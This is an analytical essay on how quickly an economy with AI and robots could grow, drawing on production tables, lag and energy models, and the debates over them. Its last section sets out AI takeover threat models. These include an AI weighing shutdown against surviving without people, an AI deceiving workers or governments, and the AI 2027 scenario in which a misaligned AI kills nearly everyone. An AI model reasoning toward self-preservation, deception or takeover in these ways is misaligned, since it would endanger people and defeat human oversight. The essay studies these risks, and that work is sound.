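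The result is not specific to America. Assuming free labour and using coarser data for 18 rich countries, Binder gets rates from 0.39 in Germany to 1.14 in Ireland. Ireland's figure is inflated because multinational companies book profits there that were earned elsewhere, and Britain's figure of 0.92 reflects faulty data on capital. Without those two countries, the average is 0.54, the same as the American figure on the same data.

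### What waiting does to growth

The equation so far treats a machine as productive the moment someone makes it. To see what a construction lag does, take an economy with a single kind of capital, *K*, which produces *aK* of new capital each year. If new capital takes *L* years to come into use, the amount that starts work today is what the economy produced *L* years ago:

d*K*/d*t* = *aK*(*t* − *L*)

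Suppose the capital grows steadily, so that *K*(*t*) = *e*^(*gt*). Substituting this gives *ge*^(*gt*) = *ae*^(*g*(*t* − *L*)), and dividing both sides by *e*^(*gt*) leaves

*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gL*)

The unknown *g* is on both sides, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error, raising its guess whenever the right-hand side comes out larger than the guess and lowering it whenever it comes out smaller. With *a* = 0.8, the results are:

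| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 35 months |

A lag slows growth but never stops it, because the economy can always have more projects under way at once. The lag's effect also shrinks as growth slows, because a slower-growing economy loses less by waiting.

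When Binder applies a half-year lag to the products of all 400 industries, the full model's rate falls from 0.79 to 0.58, close to the simple formula's 0.59.

The lag is shorter than the construction time because builders commit materials throughout construction. If a factory takes six months to build, the foundations are laid about six months before it opens and the last machines are installed just before, so the average lag is about three months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish most buildings in three to six months. The rates of 0.59 to 0.95 assume average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, which leaves some room for delay.

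Long lags also reduce the growth gained from better machines. If an AI doubled the output of every factory, raising *a* from 0.8 to 1.6, the growth rate would double with no lag but rise only from 0.38 to 0.54 with a two-year lag. Shortening construction would then become more valuable.

### Consumption and clean energy

Owners would want to consume some of what their machines made. One standard formula for how much a planner should reinvest gives a growth rate of (*g* − ρ)/η, where ρ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. Setting ρ to 0.1 and η to 1.5 gives almost exactly the last row of Binder's table, with doubling in 2.2 years at the round-the-clock rate and 1.2 years with no stops.

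Competition might push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the industry of the second after two years. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to consume little, though it is unclear how little their citizens would tolerate.

Energy is a bigger problem for the estimate than consumption, because owners can choose to consume less. Binder doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling, partly to allow for replacing fossil fuels, which lowers the round-the-clock rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. But when he models full electrification directly, the rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, even at the lower costs expected for 2030. The headline range therefore describes an economy that still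 burns a lot of fossil fuel. If construction lags lowered the electrified rates in the same proportion, to roughly 0.38 to 0.42, doubling would take 20 to 22 months. More storage would slow growth further.

Solar power slows growth so much because of its long payback time, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. The whole economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time of any industry it depends on. The payback time is about a month for today's mix of power stations and about 18 days for steel, so neither limits growth much by itself. It is 1.57 years for a grid of solar panels, which caps growth at 0.64 a year. Other industries lower the rate to 0.48, compared with 1.15 for the same economy on fossil fuels. The 0.48 and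 1.15 figures exclude construction lags and capital that only human workers need, such as offices.

### Better methods and better machines

All these rates assume American methods of 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive and interest rates low. Binder has also calculated what would happen if the methods changed to suit an economy with cheap robots, using only techniques that already exist or once did. He considers several changes:

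- Companies could do without offices, canteens, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this one.
- AI could bring average factories closer to the standard of the best.
- Manufacturers could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so durability would hardly be worth paying for.
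- Industries could go back to methods that use more labour and less equipment. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per tonne, which is an advantage when the workers are cheap robots.

The American economy's Von Neumann growth rate, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machines. That raised output per worker, but it also increased the capital required for each unit of output.

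Together these changes give a central estimate of between 1 and 2 a year, or doubling in four to eight months. This is less reliable than the first result, because only 97 of the 398 industries make something Binder could compare across the decades, and the estimates for management and durability depend on rough judgements. He has not recalculated the effect of resource depletion for the new methods.

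New technology could raise the limit much further, at least for power. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 a day would repay its energy in ten days. In the fourth part of his series, Binder designs a whole system to be nearly that fast. Its thin panels and iron-air batteries are built to last one year instead of 25, and power lines carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres. Taken alone, it repays its energy in about 10.4 days. But the factories that make it also take energy to build, and the faster the economy grows, the younger those factories are and the less each has produced. Binder represents this with a second term, so that the payback time becomes 10.4 + 154*g* days, where *g* is now a rate per day. At the fastest possible rate, *g* multiplied by the payback time equals 1, which gives

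154*g*² + 10.4*g* = 1

and *g* = 0.054 a day, or doubling in 13 days. Supply delays and factory construction extend this to 16.

The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The result is a limit for one industry rather than a forecast for the economy. Even with free energy, the economy in Binder's tables would grow at a rate of only about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would hold it back. He expects vehicles, robots and chips to be harder to speed up than power, and harder to analyse.

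Forethought reaches similarly short doubling times by another route. In many industries, costs halve after every few doublings of cumulative production. If robots followed this pattern, and if halving their cost doubled their growth rate, their number would double one to five times before growth became twice as fast. Suppose that takes three doublings and that the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. These periods add up to six years, by which time the number of robots would be infinite. The pattern has to break down before then, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the calculation ignores factories and other capital, whose costs may fall more slowly. The calculation is a reason to expect some acceleration, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

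### How far to trust the numbers

The tables measure goods in dollars, which is a smaller weakness than it seems. If the price of metal doubled in the two-good economy, each machine would use twice as many dollars of metal, while each dollar of metal would require half as many machines. These changes cancel out, and *g* stays at 0.48. Dollar figures are misleading when one industry sells very different things under one heading, or when the accounts don't describe what the factories physically do, as in Ireland.

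The first of these is common. Binder uses 398 industries for current inputs, but the government reports total capital for only about 70 groups, so every industry in a group gets the same ratio of capital to output. A plant that makes the most advanced chips may therefore appear to need no more capital per unit of output than one that assembles ordinary electronics. Using coarser groups does not always exaggerate growth; the rate fell from 0.61 to 0.54 when Binder reduced the American data to 45 industries. But the tables record what parts cost, not how fast their makers could expand, so they would not reveal a bottleneck in a small but essential industry such as lithography machines.

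Assuming fixed production methods is cautious in some ways, since it rules out substitutes for scarce parts and savings from mass production. But it is also optimistic, because it implies that a steel industry many times larger would work like today's, with the same distances to mines and the same ore quality except where Binder has corrected for it. The model also treats the economy as closed, so the United States would have to make whatever it now imports.

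A smaller question is how fast machines wear out when they run continuously. The official figures give wear per year, regardless of working hours. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the round-the-clock rate would fall by about 0.025 a year and the rate with no stops by about 0.09.

The calculation also leaves out research. Binder assumes that someone has already developed AI and robots that can do every job, with computing needs in line with Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, so growth would not depend on new discoveries. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. The boom would still require some engineering, because an economy that doubled several times would have to redesign its motors to use aluminium wire and its power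 supply to run on something other than oil.

A doubling time of one to two years has the best support of these estimates because it is based on methods that companies have already used at full scale. A doubling time of a few months is plausible but depends on several changes working together, and a few weeks would require machines that nobody has built.

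## The transition from today's economy

Even if robots and AI could do every job tomorrow, the American economy would not start doubling every year, because it makes too few machines and too little metal. Service businesses such as dental clinics cannot be converted to make machine tools, so the few factories that make machines would first have to build more factories like themselves.

Binder modelled how long this would take, using the same government tables simplified to 71 industries. His simpler model, which treats all capital alike, shows the basic mechanism.

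### Growing from a small start

Suppose investors set up a group of fully automated factories. The group reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows at the Von Neumann growth rate, *g*. The rest of the economy, which produces *Y* a year, also puts a share *s* of its output into the group:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If the group starts with nothing and *Y* stays constant, then after *t* years

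*K* = (*sY*/*g*) × (*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated group produces as much as the old economy. If it takes *k* dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, that happens when *K* = *kY*, or after

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

years. With *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, the results are:

| Share of GDP invested each year | Time until output doubles |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years |
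| 1% | 8.7 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years |

In Binder's rounded figures, the doubling takes about five years if 13% of GDP is invested and about twelve if 0.1% is. The United States now spends about 13% of GDP on buildings, equipment and other physical capital. He treats this as a rough upper limit because the automated factories would have little use for the economy's other output. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only eight years, since the group can make up the difference with seven more doublings of its own. A fairly small number of patient investors could therefore start the process.

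The model's weakness is that it lets investors buy whatever they need. Much of that 13% is housing, and a country that builds a lot of houses can't immediately supply the same value of machine tools.

### Rebuilding 71 industries

In the larger model, a planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and which industries expand. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. The planner must replace worn-out machines and keep consumption at today's level, and can invest only what is left. Foreign trade continues unchanged.

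The planner's final goal has little effect on most of the transition. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, someone who wants as many shoes as possible in the distant future should first move the economy towards its fastest-growing mix of goods, let it grow, and switch to shoes only near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey will go out of the way to reach a motorway.

Binder uses electricity and other utilities to measure progress because every industry needs energy. Without construction lags, their output grows as follows:

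| Utilities output | Free labour, today's hours | Robots and computing paid for, today's hours | Robots and computing paid for, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The first doubling takes 2.4 to 4.3 years, and the second takes about half as long. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. Paying for the robots and computing has little effect on the timing. Running the equipment round the clock saves almost two years.

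Machinery and metals double within months because their output starts so low. Utilities take the longest to double among the industries that matter most for growth. They are already a large part of the economy, so the planner has less room to redirect resources towards them, and power stations need a lot of capital. The number of robots passes 20 million in about year four, roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimates of how fast factories could make them.

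Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, even if nothing went to waste. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people are using most of them, and houses contain little that a steel mill needs.

### Lags and saving

Construction lags slow the transition considerably. Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years plausible, assuming that robots build day and night. The first doubling also depends on how much of its output the economy reinvests, including what it spends on replacing old equipment. With equipment running round the clock, the results are:

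| Share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| At most 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| At most 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder concludes that energy output would probably double in four to five years. With a half-year lag and half of output reinvested, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

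The estimate of four to five years assumes that Americans reinvest much more of their output than they do now. If they went on consuming about four-fifths of what they produce, the first doubling would take nearly six years even without lags. A military race could push reinvestment much higher, while attractive new consumer goods could keep it low.

Unlike real investors, the planner also knows exactly what every industry will need, so it never builds a steel mill years before anyone wants the steel. The results are therefore close to the fastest possible transition with today's methods, rather than a forecast. Binder notes that the transition could be slower than modelled because investors may take time to respond and early robot crews may build slowly. It could also be faster, because the economy may already have shifted towards machinery and automation by the time AI can do every job.

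### People working under AI direction

The early boom might require more factory workers. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first and give owners a reason to restart idle factories. AI could direct many of the new workers.

Davidson and Hadshar think such AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. Forethought gives the estimate as the product of three factors:

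| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better individual work | About 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 | The top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 | Office workers change jobs after AI takes over their work |

The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down because they are uncertain about all of them.

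The first factor comes from two studies of variation between workers. A worker three standard deviations above average, or about one in 700, produces 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in the other. AI would have to bring an ordinary worker up to that level with advice alone. Some of the difference probably comes from strength, dexterity and long practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar round up partly because AI might find better methods than the best workers use.

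The second factor comes from three papers on differences between firms. They imply that raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply its output by 1.7 to 3.7. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations instead of three because AI could quickly improve planning but not a firm's equipment. The first two factors may overlap, since some firms are productive because they employ good workers.

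The third factor has no source. Former office workers could staff a night shift using the day shift's machines, but employing more of them would require new tools and workplaces.

With the lower figures for workers and firms and no extra workers, the gain would be 1.5 × 1.7, or about 2.6. With the higher figures and twice as many workers, it would be 2 × 3.7 × 2, or about 15. The lower end is more plausible for total output, because making ten times as many goods would take far more metal and electricity. In Binder's model, energy output takes 4.1 years to double at today's working hours even when labour is free, and well-directed human workers could hardly double it faster.

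Even a twofold or threefold gain would matter, because it could arrive early and help build the first robot factories. But it would happen only once, since people can work only so efficiently. Further growth would require more workers or machines to replace them.

### If some tasks still need people

All these estimates assume that machines eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that growth will speed up only slowly because the tasks left to people, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. A car factory with unlimited engines and one person to fit the brakes still produces very few cars.

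In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti projected that output would be 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than if growth had stayed constant. The March revision lowers the 2060 figure to 13%. It also adds a much faster scenario, in which machines of every kind improve as quickly as computers have. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means that the model is no longer realistic, but the scenario shows how much the result depends on the speed of automation.

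In the fast scenario in Jones's slides in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth rises to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) says growth in that scenario reaches this level by 2040.

Binder answers that workers who lose one task can do another. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. A small example shows how both sides' results can be right, even though they seem to contradict each other.

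Suppose production consists of 20 equally important tasks, with five people working on each. Machines take over 19 tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks must stay in fixed proportions, like wheels and cars. If the five people on the last task carry on as before, output increases by a factor of

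20^(σ/(1 − σ))

If the other 95 people join them, the last task gets 20 times as much labour, and output is 20 times higher again.

| σ | Five people on the last task | All 100 people on the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 20 times |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 42 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder's 20-fold growth comes from the cautious case in which tasks can't replace one another but workers can move freely. Jones and Tonetti use the other formula, with σ at 0.3, to show how little a burst of automation would achieve if nothing else changed.

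Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's calculation that replacing all mental work, taken as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%, which seems to conflict with Forethought's tenfold gain. The same formula gives Jones's figure when σ is 0.2, since 2^0.25 is 1.19. His calculation leaves manual work unchanged, whereas Forethought expects AI to make manual workers more productive and office workers to join them.

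Jones and Tonetti's full simulation lets people move to the remaining tasks. Its growth is slow mainly because automation is slow. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. At that rate, reducing it from 19% to 5% would take another 79 years. At 4% a year, the starting rate in the fast scenario, it would take 33 years. Both rates increase over time in the simulation, so it would take less time than this, but neither comes close to the pace of automation if robots learned most physical jobs within a few years.

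The historical estimates are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how many of them machines did in each period, a step they call "heroic". More importantly, past automation replaced one task at a time, and general-purpose robots might not. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, with energy rather than human labour as the main constraint. The 2030 date looks optimistic, given how unevenly robots perform today, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact year.

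Jones and Tonetti's model also spreads new ideas across all tasks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks holding them back. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, which could relieve the shortage of human labour directly.

Binder's reply has a weakness too, because it assumes that freed workers can do the remaining job. A former accountant could probably learn to secure containers on a ship within weeks, but few could quickly replace a specialist who repairs lithography machines. If such specialists were the last people the system needed, the first column of the table would be more realistic for several years. But growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, or roughly a decade at the speeds in Binder's model, which leaves time to train people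 or automate the task.

The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti estimate the growth of income, which includes the value of nursing and teaching. Binder counts physical output, such as steel, which can expand without robots that can teach young children. Of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades, only rewiring a renovated building is clearly part of physical production.

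### Demand and diminishing returns

Factories also need someone to use what they make. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Hammond argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outpace consumption, profits would collapse, and the economy would fill with unused capital, like China's empty housing developments. Even if a product gets cheaper to make with every sale, some customers will eventually want something else.

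Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double at least three times before meeting those needs. But needs create demand only if people have money. If robots replaced most paid work and their owners kept the profits, many people who wanted a better house could not buy one. Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else, or buy weapons themselves, so what gets bought would depend heavily on politics.

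Hammond's other main objection concerns diminishing returns. He is answering a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that if AI can replace human labour, the economy can add AI workers the way it adds machines. More output then buys more workers and machines, which produce still more output. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth, which they define as 30% a year for the world economy, is hard to avoid under these conditions.

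Hammond replies that extra workers become less useful as their number grows, and cites Qatar, where migrants are plentiful and badly paid. This is true if everything else stays the same. But in Binder's calculation, factories, mines and power stations grow along with the robots, so only inputs that the economy can't reproduce, such as land and rich ore, cause diminishing returns.

He also points out that accumulation can sustain growth permanently only if output rises at least in proportion to capital. In the standard formula, output is proportional to *K*^α, where *K* is capital, and growth eventually fades if α is even slightly below 1. This matters much less for the transition than for the distant future. If α were 0.9 and the economy kept reinvesting the same share of output, each doubling of capital would lower its growth rate by about 7%. After ten doublings, the economy would have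 1,024 times as much capital and would still be growing half as fast as at the start.

### Regulation and deliberate slowing

Rules can keep people in jobs that machines could do. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) caps the share of tasks that AI can take over, partly because some rules require human involvement. It also notes that the costs of checking, liability and integration discourage companies from using AI that works. If every new power station needed a licensed engineer's signature, a shortage of engineers could slow the whole expansion. Such a rule might also prevent serious accidents, so removing it would not necessarily be an improvement.

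Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial boom but not stop it, because competition would lead countries to abandon restraint. Even if the United States and China both held back, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. The temptation to go ahead would also remain, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

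Some competitors have nevertheless asked to slow down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) opposes a general pause but outlines legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Such waits would have little direct effect on an industrial build-out that takes years, and would mainly delay the AI needed to start it.

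Binder's argument is strongest against a country or company that holds back alone. An agreement that bound its rivals too would remove much of the reason to race, provided each side could check on the others. Checking might be easier for industry than for software, since mines, power stations and robot factories are large and visible from space. A country that secretly broke the agreement would also need years to double its energy output, which would give others time to notice and respond.

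Nobody has shown whether governments would reach such an agreement, so Vasco Grilo's objection still applies. He argued on the forum page for Moorhouse's interview with Binder that growth can be possible without being likely. Binder's model describes what could happen after full automation if investors pursued growth and governments let them. If full automation, investment and permission each had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 22%. These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones can't be worked out from production tables.

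Rising prices could be an early sign that a boom had begun. If Binder is right about how investors would behave, machine tools and construction would become more expensive before the output of energy or robots rose much.

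## Whether AI systems could keep production going without people

An economy could double in size every year and still depend on a few thousand people for work that no machine could do, such as finding faults in the machines that print chips. If those people stopped working, production would eventually begin to fail.

Self-sufficient AI, as Ajeya Cotra defines it, would have no such dependence and could go on multiplying if every human died.

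### What the machines would have to do

The most urgent task would be to keep the power on, which Planned Obsolescence compares to the way a living body constantly repairs itself. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, power lines and data centers, eventually replace them all, and repair one another. Chips last for years, so replacing them could wait, but the system would eventually need working chip factories and everything that supplies them.

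The AI would also have to grow. At first it could run more copies of itself on the same chips by writing more efficient code or training smaller models to do the same work. Once those savings ran out, every new copy would need more quartz, wafers, data centres and power. Over longer periods the AI would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself from rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Doing all this indefinitely is much harder than running for a year on stored parts.

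In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that taking all the people out of any major part of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. Combine harvesters have made farms far more productive, but without people they would stand in the fields. She defines three milestones for a sector. It reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce anything at all, parity when removing the AI would cost more output than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. These invented figures illustrate the definitions:

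| Stage | Output with people and AI | Without people | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 60 |
| Parity | 100 | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 5 |

To be self-sufficient, AI systems must perform adequately in every sector that AI production depends on and produce enough to replace whatever wears out. The second requirement is not very demanding on average. Suppose an automated industry makes new equipment each year equal to 90% of its existing stock, while 10% of that stock wears out. If people vanished, the industry could lose eight-ninths of its output and still replace what wears out.

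But the losses would be uneven. If machines could make 99 of 100 essential parts without human help, production would stop once the stock of the remaining part ran out.

### Why killing everyone could be suicide

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI might look like everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. In a world like today's, it argues, "murdering all humans is suicide" for the AI, because power stations would soon have no operators and chip factories would have no engineers.

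One objection is that a very capable AI could work out how to do these jobs afterwards. AI Impacts answers that the AI would be staking its future on skills it had never tried. It could practise beforehand, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also try to persuade or enslave the people with the right skills. But it would need all of them, and they live in many countries and have little in common, so this would be harder than winning over a group it chose.

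Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI would also need to manage without people to cause human extinction. His other three requirements are that it aim to cause extinction, control physical systems that could do so, and be able to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover, so the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. This applies even to an AI that does not care about its own survival, though it would only have to last until extinction was complete.

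The dependence argument has several limits:

- It assumes that the AI values its survival. AI Impacts reasons that an AI with long-term goals would have to survive to pursue them, and that one without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone. It accepts that some people kill others and themselves, and that an AI might do the same.
- The AI has to judge its own dependence correctly. Carl Feynman forgot abrasive powder when he listed the inputs for his self-copying machine shop, and the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day. An overconfident AI could make the same kind of mistake about a much longer list, and dependence would not deter it.
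- The alternative may be worse for the AI. If it expected people to shut it down and saw only a 5% chance of surviving if it did nothing, a 20% chance of surviving without them could look attractive.
- Automation weakens the argument. Each job that robots take over removes one way in which killing people would harm the AI.

A reader of the AI Impacts post also complained that it overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce these problems. For example, chips last about five to seven years, but if they failed at random after six years on average, 1% would still work after about 28 years. An AI that could keep those chips powered and run on so few would have decades to learn to make more. If chips all wore out at about the same age, it would have less time, though spares kept switched off might last longer.

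An AI's dependence on human workers would also do little to prevent it from taking over, because an AI that controlled governments, armies or money would have a practical reason to keep people alive and working.

### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. In their debate later that year, Timothy B. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it would never happen. They disagree much less about AI's intelligence. Lee had already written that he would not be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough good robots.

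They also differ on how many people would still have to help the robots. Cotra guesses thousands and Lee tens of millions. The number depends partly on how scattered the remaining tasks are. Suppose 20,000 mines, power stations and factories each need one hour of human work a day, at unpredictable times. That is 140,000 hours a week, which 3,500 people working 40 hours each could do if all the sites were in one place. If each site needs its own person on call around the clock, it takes 4.2 people per site, or 84,000 in all.

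An AI could reduce the number of workers it needs by using fewer sites, and it wouldn't need factories for most consumer goods. But as long as it relied on some human workers, it would need farms, homes and medicine to keep them working. Replacing the last few thousand workers would therefore shrink the supply chain disproportionately.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about durability. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra asked whether steady yearly doubling would settle the question. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production has begun, but said that nobody can predict when a robot will become reliable enough. One forecast puts humanoid shipments at 60,000 in 2026. If output then doubles every year, the cumulative total will pass 100 million during 2036.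 That is close to Cotra's ten-year date, but it assumes that today's designs are already good enough to count and that none wear out.

Cotra's forecast rests partly on the possibility that AI will invent a technology unlike today's robots, such as tiny machines partly based on biology, and skip much of the industry that robots would need. Lee thinks very intelligent AI would probably find such an alternative, but that it could take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes are in some ways far more sophisticated than birds, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

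Little research exists that could settle this part of the dispute. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls for engineering studies of what people could build with abundant AI labour, and identifies only one public example, Binder's work on energy.

Cotra also expects quick deployment, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. This is plausible for AI companies and chip designers, which already automate their work as fast as they can. It is less convincing for power lines and mines, where machines would need long trials on site, as self-driving cars did on real roads. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes one odd problem that arose there, when Waymo's cars crowded into a car park at night and honked at one another incessantly.

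Recent events have favoured Cotra on software. In March 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she wrote that she had underestimated AI, because some of her January predictions were already coming true. That is weak evidence about how long robot joints will last. Her ten-year forecast probably requires reliable general-purpose robots, or a new technology to replace them, to enter mass production before 2030, so it looks optimistic. Lee's figure of less than 10% within 20 years seems too low, because it makes little allowance for AI speeding up the engineering of robots.

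### People who work for an AI

Forethought expects AI systems to direct human workers before factories become autonomous. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could affordably replace them, though he hopes people would not put up with it. If he is right that good robots will take a long time, the stage in which AI directs human workers could last for decades.

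Paid workers are the simplest case. They don't have to share the AI's aims or even know them, just as a miner doesn't have to know what a car company plans to do with its steel. People have already accepted such jobs on a small scale, at the shop in San Francisco. Hiring them depends on the AI's access to money and on the law, so owners, banks and courts could stop it. Supporters might work without pay, but an AI that needed millions of workers would be unlikely to find enough of them.

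Deception becomes harder to maintain as the number of people grows. If each person had a 1% chance a year of discovering the truth and exposing it, the deception would have a 61% chance of lasting a year with 50 people and about a 0.004% chance with 1,000. Real discoveries are not independent, and people may ignore a warning, but large numbers still offer some protection against deception.

An AI that coerced people into working would need someone or something to enforce its orders. Coercion is also a poor way to get skilled work, because a technician can do a repair badly and the fault may not appear for months. The AI would have to know the job well enough to check the work.

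Workers' bargaining power therefore depends on their expertise as well as their numbers. If the AI knows how to do every job and needs people only for manual work, it can replace a worker who refuses with almost anyone else. Workers could then lose most of their bargaining power even while the AI still depended on human labour as a whole. A few specialists whose knowledge the AI lacked might have more influence than a million people following its instructions.

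### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of how an AI might stop depending on people is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company builds an AI far more intelligent than people, with goals its developers did not intend. By 2028 the AI advises the government and has convinced the armed forces that China is developing terrifying weapons. China's AI makes the same case to the Chinese government about the United States.

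Both countries then create special economic zones, where the AI plans production and the government waives regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs come to work there for very high pay. The AI gives them detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. The AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, once the robot economy can run without them.

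The scenario in *AI 2027* fits the dependence argument, since the AI waits until it can manage without people. AI Impacts expected people to notice an AI learning to run its own industry. In the scenario everyone does notice, but governments and investors pay for it because they want weapons and profits. Noticing such preparation protects people only if they see it as a threat and can still stop it.

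The production figures are much less convincing than the politics. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5–10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière thought plausible two years later, at the end of 2030. They assumed ordinary human managers and no help from robots, but even the best manager would have to wait for factories to be built.

Whether making a million robots a month would be a large increase depends on what counts as a robot. The world made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. A million simple machines a month would be well below that rate, but such machines could not run a copper smelter.

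The AI Futures Project thinks the zones would double their output in about a year if fully autonomous, and faster while they could trade with the rest of the economy. It notes that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence, because the factory produces cars, not more car factories. Binder's production tables support a similar doubling time, but only after the economy has spent several years building the right mix of industries.

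Marcus also criticizes the method in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calling the scenario a work of fiction that persuades through storytelling rather than forecasting. This is a fair warning about the exact dates, though a story can still show a plausible order of events. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects to a similar forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on the grounds that greatly expanding the output of one advanced product requires expanding the supply of all its components. Binder's calculation includes those suppliers and still shows rapid growth, though a small bottleneck could be hidden in his tables.

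Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, distinguishes the bottlenecks that slow AI research from those that slow automation, such as building factories and getting permits. A sudden acceleration in AI research would not remove the construction bottlenecks. If the scenario's industrial events happened several years later, they would still happen in the same order, but people would have more time to react.

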